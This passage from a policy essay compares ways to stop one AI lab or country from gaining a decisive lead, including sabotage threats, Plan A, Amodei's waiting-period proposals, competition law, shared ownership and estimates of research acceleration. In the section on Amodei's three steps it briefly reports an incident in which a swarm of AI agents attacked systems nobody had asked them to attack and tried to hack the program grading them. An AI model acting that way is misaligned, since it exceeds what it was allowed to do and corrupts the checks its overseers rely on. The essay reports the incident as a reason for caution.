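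Katzke and Futerman used the same incentive to argue against a national superintelligence project, because China would have reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of attack will prevent such a project from starting. Relying on this threat is attractive because it needs no treaty or world authority, and because states may well behave this way whatever anyone recommends.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. In a comment on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author observes that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can detect them. With AI, the signal would be a judgment by a group of experts, who often disagree, that an intelligence explosion had started or might have started. The comment is about Plan A's version of the threat, but it applies even more here, because states have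 no agreed right to inspect each other's labs.

Nobody has a good definition of a bid for dominance. A company training its next commercial model and a government seeking world domination could use the same building, the same chips and, for a long time, the same methods. A state that attacks on weak evidence will bomb ordinary businesses and may start a needless war. If it waits for strong evidence, the rival may already have copied the weights elsewhere or built AI good enough to defend the data centre. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can deter even if it comes after an attack, sabotage has to happen before the AI project succeeds.

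States might also respond to the threat by hiding and dispersing their projects, which would make the signal even weaker. Plan A is partly meant to fix these problems. Its auditors would provide better evidence, and each side would agree in advance that the other could destroy its new compute.

### If the deal collapsed

Plan A creates a danger that Tom Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal slows the development of better methods but lets the world build far more chips, which Davidson compares to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the streets with dry wood. The chips do permitted work during the slowdown, but if the deal broke down, their owners could immediately switch them to AI research.

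In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so each 100-fold increase makes it about 25 times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

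A faster explosion is a serious problem for parity because it makes a small head start more valuable. At 25 times the speed, a one-week head start in 2033 would be worth about as much as a six-month one in 2030. By 2040, a head start of seven hours would be worth as much. If two countries were level, the one that cheated first might gain a decisive lead within days, so each would be tempted to cheat before the other did. A country that cheated could also use every method that the Consortium had considered too dangerous, because labs would have published them all.

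The exact figures are probably too dramatic. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that the explosion would be between 3.5 and 8 times slower with a tenth of the compute. If the same range holds when compute increases, a year-long explosion would shrink to between six days and a month in 2033. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that some research takes time however many chips a lab has. This makes an explosion lasting less than a day hard to believe, but even one lasting two months would leave little time for diplomacy.

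Davidson doubts that the threat to destroy compute would prevent cheating. Inspectors would have to detect a breach within days, even if the cheat had millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. The rival would then have to destroy the data centres before troops arrived to defend them. Adding countries could make the threat harder to carry out. If Europe caught up and split its data centres between sites near America and sites near China, neither power could destroy all of them without the other's help.

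He worries most that governments would not carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the Americans could soon rebuild.

China would also come out of the exchange relatively weaker. In 2040 it would have 20% of the world's compute to America's 35%, a little over half as much. Each country would also store chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If only the stored chips survived, China would have a tenth as much compute as America. China's leaders might prefer to join the race. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI carry out the destruction without human approval, but few governments would give AI the power to wreck their economy.

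### Chips or methods

In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one author argues for letting compute grow because algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. If legal labs improve mainly by using more chips, a covert project with only a few chips can't copy most of the improvement. Larger models that reason in readable English may also be safer than smaller ones that use neuralese.

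Progress through better methods gives covert projects more to steal. Relying on more chips instead reduces that risk, but it gives anyone who breaks the deal far more compute to redirect.

Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting methods improve slowly. His best argument is that governments could add chips later if needed but would hate to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. Larsen agrees that a version of the plan that limits compute deserves its own detailed scenario and might be easier to enforce. Davidson's order seems better, unless covert projects turn out to have a lot of hardware.

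How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast explosion, Plan A might create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Who decides what is dangerous

Total transparency would produce an enormous amount of evidence, which people would still have to interpret. Missing chips could reflect an accounting error or a covert project, and a promising experiment could be harmless or the start of an intelligence explosion. Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disputes over what the evidence means.

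In the scenario, a Chinese company gets early results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and finally agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disagreements. A country could also use the threat of destroying compute to win an unrelated dispute, especially if it depended less on AI than its rival.

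One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure and still think the plan is better than no deal. That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point. Two governments could also reduce the problem by keeping a disputed method banned until both approve it, much as both must agree to loosen a limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. This rule would not help with evidence of cheating, because waiting to act on it is risky.

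Plan A's transparency supplement describes poor decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying way the plan could fail, and gives this as the main reason for making research public. Outside experts could then expose a bad safety argument, but they couldn't make a president act on their findings.

### Parity and the six conditions

Plan A covers more of the inputs to AI than the other proposals do, because it regulates chips, training and the use of AI for research. It would also log the use of AI to design chips. But it deliberately doesn't restrict ideas, so it might miss a discovery that needs only a few chips. It would cover countries well if America and China could persuade the others to join by offering them access to AI, data centres on their own soil and a share of the wealth.

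Rival companies and much of the public would be watching the research campuses, so breaches there should be detected quickly. Whether detection would be quick enough depends on how much compute the Consortium allows. Plan A gives each side the physical means to stop a breach by the other, while Scher and colleagues' treaty provides no such means against nuclear powers. Plan A's main weakness is that a side may be unwilling to use them.

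The deal is meant to be temporary. Alexander expects it would eventually collapse, as arms control agreements have, or that cheaper chips and better methods would let small groups build dangerous AI. He notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. By his account, a covert project would need more than a decade to catch up, so the Consortium has about that long to solve alignment. If it failed, the plan is to continue the pause, but with more chips in the world and more people able to misuse them.

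Plan A best meets the condition that whoever controls it must not gain the decisive lead, because it has no single regulator, each country supervises its own companies, and dozens of labs have similar AI. The two governments could still collude. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that they might adopt the plan's controls on chips without its protections for everyone else. The essay also warns that governments could read most of what people ask AI to do, since the plan guarantees private use for only a small part of the world's compute. An author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, so the Consortium could remove some of this danger by allowing more of it.

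Mutual Assured AI Malfunction fails most of the conditions on its own. Only states with good spies and long-range weapons could enforce it, they might recognise a breach too late, and the threat becomes less useful as projects get smaller and easier to hide. It avoids creating a central controller, but it protects states only from each other, not from a government or leading lab that turns AI against its own country. A lab could gain a decisive lead over everyone at home while foreign governments were still debating whether to attack.

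## The case for regulating competing companies

Most of the proposals so far need something that does not exist yet, such as a treaty, a shared project, a world authority or a deal between the United States and China. Some people think none of these is necessary, because several strong companies can keep each other in check, and if one starts to pull away, its own government can slow it down with ordinary laws.

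The frontier labs are close enough to each other that regulation could plausibly keep them competing. At the end of 2025, the lab with the most computing power had less than three times as much as the lab ranked fifth. A company that turned its AI against everyone else would face several others whose AI was almost as good and could help its victims defend themselves. It would also face a government that could arrest its managers and cut off its electricity. The government would not need its own frontier model to do this, so nobody would have to trust officials with one. If a lab hid a serious mistake, its competitors would have the knowledge and the motive to expose it.

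A government can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the commentator Michael Parekh in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). But taking a model off the market does not stop a lab from using it internally, which is how a lead is most likely to grow.

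Competition has a serious drawback because it puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Regulating competition well therefore requires rules that slow all the companies at once.

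### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed such rules in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

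Amodei was mainly worried about losing control of AI, not about one lab dominating the others, but recursive self-improvement could cause both. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

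His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as a lab's employees. They would examine a lab's finished models and how it trains them, check that it keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with evaluators. Evaluators could help a great deal in spotting a dangerous lead, because they could notice that a new model was doing most of a lab's research long before the company released it.

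The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI publicly welcomed the plan on the day it came out, though two days earlier Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Agreeing in principle is easy, but the labs still have to agree on who slows down and by how much.

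Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, especially China's, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial advantage in compute. Amodei's plan would therefore restrain individual labs while preserving the democracies' lead. China would have little reason to accept this unless it feared losing control of its own AI or gained something else from the deal.

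Countries outside the coalition have a similar complaint. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei claims, one group of democracies can't govern them alone. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would take much longer to create, but the objection is fair, because a country that depended on the coalition's AI would be no safer from domination if five companies competed to supply it than if one did.

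### Five principles for a law

Amodei had already called for mandatory tests in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted them to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles:

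1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
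4. A speed limit would prevent AI from rapidly building its own successors.
5. The government would pace the frontier as a whole.

The power to block internal use is especially important because a lab could gain a decisive lead without ever selling its best model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, supports giving the government this power. He expects many judgments to be disputed because nobody knows how to measure these risks well, but he would rather have the government make them than the companies.

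Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Liability is particularly weak against a decisive lead, because a company that could dominate the government would not have to pay damages.

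### A speed limit on self-improvement

Labs have used AI in their research for years, for example to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, an AI might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it. To prevent it, he proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

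A mandatory pause between models would slow the process that could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Suppose a lab takes 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The lab could build six models in about 236 days, and the last would take less than four days. If it had to stop work for 60 days between models, it would need about 536 days. The pause has the largest effect when progress is fastest, which is when a lead is most dangerous.

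In reality the lab would not stand idle. Dewi Gould and J Bostock point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that its research would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, which published its own estimates the day before:

| Measure | What it would delay | Median or modelled delay | Source |
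|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
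| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day wait, as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of the six-week delay at only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All the estimates in the table are very uncertain, and they come from the same project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

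Whether the rule prevents a decisive lead may depend as much on its wording as on the number of days. Anthropic's wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same wording, the leading lab would have to wait, while a rival whose new model only matched the leader's could use it immediately. The rival might then catch up a little with every generation. A rule that made every lab wait would slow AI progress but leave the order of the labs unchanged.

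The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger measures, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Labs might then have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, with the code and results of that research made public. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including better models. Because the percentages would be the same for everyone, a lab with three times as many chips would still have three times as much compute for research. Another option is to bar labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training, a much longer version of Amodei's wait.

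They think the best system would eventually be one in which independent assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as a risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month. A lab that stayed just under that limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing one, so the limit would have to be far lower if the labs were to run for long.

### What companies have to do now

The main measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor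 to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for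 finishing their work.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, far less than today's largest runs use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

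Those are strong powers over a company that wants European customers. But a lab that expected to dominate the world economy would not care about losing 3% of one year's revenue. It might also keep its best model out of the European market and use it only for research. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

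None of these rules limits the size of a lead. A lab could comply fully with the AI Act and the accord and still get years ahead of everyone else by using a model only internally.

### Competition law

Competition law would not necessarily stop one company from dominating the others, because it mostly concerns how a company became dominant. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished the wilful acquisition of monopoly power from growth through a better product, business skill or luck. European law similarly allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse that position. A lab that pulled ahead by using a better method that it kept secret would therefore break no competition law. If the lab sold nothing, a court might have no market share to measure.

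The law is more useful for blocking mergers. A leading lab could otherwise buy its closest rivals, or a supplier they all depend on. Courts can also make a monopolist help its competitors. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but the government had brought the case almost five years earlier. An AI lab might go through an entire intelligence explosion in that time. Competition authorities usually act only once a company is dominant, and Sytsma's simulations suggest this would probably be too late.

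Competition law can also hinder a slowdown. If the five largest labs privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could accuse them of forming a cartel to restrict supply. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The simplest solution is a law imposing the same waiting period on everyone, because the companies would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. The Defense Production Act also allows the US government to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

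Any exemption should be narrow. If the leading labs could discuss their research plans and decide together who gets chips, they might keep out newcomers and gain a collective lead. An exemption that covered only the length of a delay, with the agreement published and open to every lab, would carry much less of this risk.

### Sharing ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests a different way to make private AI development less dangerous: letting people all over the world own the companies. Under his proposal, one or more publicly traded companies would develop AGI under government regulation. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Even China could invest, which would give its leaders something to lose if they sabotaged the project, though Bostrom expects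 that China would probably keep its own AI programme as well.

He argues that this would be fairer than a national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a national project if all Americans owned it equally and nobody else owned any of it. The model would also be quick to set up because the companies, stock markets and property laws already exist.

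But wide ownership does not guarantee shared control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others carry 10, and founders' shares, which go to key parties, carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total and all the others carried one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. Even then, shareholders could control the company only as long as a court could enforce their rights against it.

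Bostrom does not choose between one company and several, but the choice is crucial for preventing a decisive lead. In the single-company version, governments would help the company get far ahead by subsidising it, limiting its competitors' access to chips and letting it buy those competitors without antitrust interference. This would create a decisive lead and spread the profits from it. The version with several companies would be closer to the present situation, and the companies could check each other. However, Bostrom points out that if one company refused to build a harmful product, another might build it instead.

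The proposal also weakens one of the strongest checks on a leading company. Governments would promise not to nationalise it and would make seizing it legally difficult. They could still block dangerous models, but Bostrom doubts ordinary rule-making could keep up with an intelligence explosion. He suggests officials might have to work inside the company, which would make them much like Amodei's evaluators.

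### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is winning the race. He also says the company can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to enforce existing rules and make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

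Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is especially good. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and banks that break the rules face large fines. A lab that invites evaluators in can later stop inviting them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the lab's engineers, many would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. If the lab's investors paid them well, they might end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. A legal right of entry and public funding would answer much of this objection. Amodei's proposed law would provide the right of entry.

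Other critics doubt the motives behind warnings about self-improving AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that an earlier call from Anthropic for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Sceptics saw the call as a way to attract regulation while Anthropic kept racing. Regulation can help a leader if small competitors can't afford to comply. But a waiting period would set back the leading lab more than anyone else, so self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why a leader would propose one.

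The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping control, six such waits would gain humanity 84 days at most. He also criticises Anthropic for refusing to adopt the 60-to-90-day wait until its competitors do. If Anthropic is ahead, waiting unilaterally would at least shrink its lead, but once a rival caught up, further waiting would let that rival take the lead.

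To Lifland, Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, regulated competition could be a useful first stage, but it would have to become something like Plan A.

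### Holding back a leader

Regulated competition does best at keeping the government that controls it from gaining a decisive lead. The regulator would not own a frontier model, and several companies would have similar ones. A government with the power to block models could still favour one lab or take its technology, but it would first have to overcome the courts and the other labs. A national project, by contrast, would give the government the best model from the start.

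Regulation could also work well to detect and stop a domestic company. Embedded evaluators could see a lab's internal progress as it happened, and officials could order the lab to stop using a model. Both would need legal powers that no American law yet provides, and officials would have to act within days or weeks if AI progress became very fast. The June restrictions suggest that officials can act quickly, but those restrictions applied to products on the market.

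The case is much weaker abroad. An American law can't stop a Chinese lab, and neither American nor European companies can check a secret military project. Slowing American labs would probably slow Chinese labs somewhat, as Kokotajlo argues, but it would also give the Chinese labs a chance to overtake. Without an agreement to inspect each other's labs, governments would again have to rely on spies.

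Amodei's principles cover the use of AI in research better than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. But they don't limit how many chips one company can own, and a human researcher could still discover a powerful secret method. Unlike a fixed FLOP limit, a waiting period would not become outdated as training got cheaper. But it would be hard to find every lab that ought to be waiting once many more people could afford to train a strong model.

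The rule could target leads more directly, for example by barring a lab from using its best model to develop the next one until at least one independent competitor had a model about as good. Evaluators could compare the labs' unreleased models in confidence, and an agency could set a maximum wait in case no competitor caught up. The rule would stop the leading lab from using its best AI to widen the gap, at least until the maximum wait ran out. But it would also penalise success, and labs might hide what their models could do to avoid the wait. It also wouldn't help if the lab pulling ahead was in a country that had not adopted the rule.

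## How large could one lab's lead become?

How strict the rules need to be depends on how far one lab could pull ahead and how quickly the others could catch up.

### The gaps in late 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 with a record score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point gap equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

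In practice, Fable 5.2's lead lasted little more than a week. By the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top of the index. Training a frontier model takes longer than a week, so OpenAI must have had a model about as good as Fable 5.2 in-house while it appeared to be four months behind.

Converting points into months is also imprecise. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. That is 8 points below Fable 5.2, or seven months at the usual rate. But Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had the same score as Argon, came out only ten weeks before Fable 5.2, so Google was ten weeks behind when measured by Anthropic's release dates. Scores have been rising faster than the long-run trend, so each point represents less time.

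Leads used to last longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Estimates of how far open-weight models and Chinese labs lag behind vary much more, mainly because they use different measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open models' scores on a general index and finds when a proprietary model first reached them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, including some that are not public.

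| Model | Measure | Time behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | General index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General index, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open models | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Best open-weight model | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
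| DeepSeek V4 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose, April 2026 | About 2 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 | Benchmarks CAISI chose, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 are a good reason to distrust small gaps on public tests. DeepSeek V4 got 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close behind GPT-5.5's 96%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, it got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the eight-month figure is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI's index supports it, because DeepSeek V4 scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. That gap is substantial, since CAISI's scoring implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

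All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A leader that kept its best models private could therefore be much further ahead than any public index shows, and a follower could be closer than it looks, as OpenAI was in November.

### From four months to a factor of 2,000

A short lead could become a very large one if AI research sped up. The lead can be measured in effective compute, which combines hardware and methods and has been growing ten- to thirty-fold a year.

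At the low end of that range, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a lab that is four months ahead has 10^(1/3) times as much as its follower, or about twice as much. If automated research made progress ten times faster, effective compute would grow tenfold ten times a year instead of once. A lab that was still four months ahead would then have 10^(10/3) times as much as its follower, or about 2,000 times. In general, the leader has 10^(s × t) times as much effective compute as the follower, where s is the speed-up and t is the lag in years.

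The lag stays at four months if the follower does everything the leader did, four months later. By the time the follower automates its research, the leader has spent four months moving ten times as fast. From then on both labs move at the same speed, so the factor stays at about 2,000 until the leader runs out of improvements. The follower would then catch up within four months. So even in this example the lead is temporary, and it becomes decisive only if the leader uses the time to stop the follower, for instance by sabotaging its data centres.

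A factor of 2,000 is also less overwhelming than it sounds, because it equals 40 months of progress at the old pace, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the best models of July 2026. A company that had owned those models in March 2023 could have made a great deal of money and broken into many computer systems, but it could hardly have disarmed a nuclear power. The next 40 months of progress might matter far more if they took AI well past the best human experts, but the factor alone doesn't show whether they would.

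### How much research has sped up

The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At double speed, a four-month lag amounts to a factor of 4.6. Nobody has measured a speed-up close to tenfold.

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the investigation. They studied training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and internal test results for released and unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates that guess into a pace about 1.7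 times what it would be without AI's help.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic has started to pull away from its rivals, or only that it had a good year. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is the real reason, Anthropic believes it knows useful things that its competitors don't.

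Whether the speed-up will grow matters more than its present size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if each improvement keeps bringing the next one sooner, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

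Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a bottleneck that would stop a tenfold speed-up might be barely noticeable at a twofold one.

### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI can supply a lab with vast amounts of research labour, but the lab still has to test its ideas on chips. Economists often describe this tradeoff with a formula in which the speed of research is (½C^r + ½L^r)^(1/r). C is compute and L is labour, both measured relative to what the lab has now, and r describes how easily one replaces the other. A lab can make up for scarce chips with more labour if r is positive, but if r is negative, extra labour soon adds almost nothing without more chips. At r = 0, the formula becomes the square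 root of C × L.

The table applies the formula to a lab whose stock of chips stays the same. The values of r are illustrations.

| Value of r | Labour needed to double the pace | Labour needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times as much | 28 times as much |
| 0 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| −0.4 | 5.2 times as much | Impossible (the maximum is 5.7 times the pace) |

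A lab that had doubled its pace could not easily tell which of the three rows it was in, because it would need a similar amount of labour in each. The difference would become obvious only later, when a lab in one row would be heading for an intelligence explosion and a lab in another would be close to its limit. METR's evidence therefore fits both a mild outcome and an extreme one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of this type of formula to past data from four leading AI companies and got opposite answers. Labour replaced compute easily in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Tom Davidson argued the same year that a shortage of compute would probably not stop an intelligence explosion from starting, though it might slow the later stages. Scher cites both when explaining that earlier studies reached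 different conclusions about how severe the bottleneck is.

The need to test ideas at scale is a reason to expect at least some compute bottleneck. Scher writes that people who build frontier models report that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail at larger scale, so a lab has to run tests that use a lot of compute to find the ones worth keeping. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, and an AI that could predict which ideas would scale would need less compute to make the same progress.

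Whether labour can replace compute matters differently for domestic and foreign rivals. If compute is the limit, a lab's pace depends mostly on its share of the world's chips. The largest American labs have similar shares, so none of them could get very far ahead of the others. But Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so the same limit would make it harder for Chinese labs to catch up. If labour can replace compute, a Chinese lab with a good enough model could make up for its lack of chips, but an American lab trying to pull ahead of all its rivals could overcome its own chip limits in the same way.

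The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is very fast for an industry, but a lab in the middle of a ten-month intelligence explosion also could not expect its chip suppliers to speed up with it.

### How quickly rivals copy

Rivals don't have to rediscover everything the leader knows. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but it didn't publish its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and Raschka calculates that it was 130 days behind the proprietary frontier. OpenAI's unpublished method, which started a new line of AI progress, therefore gave it a lead of a little over four months.

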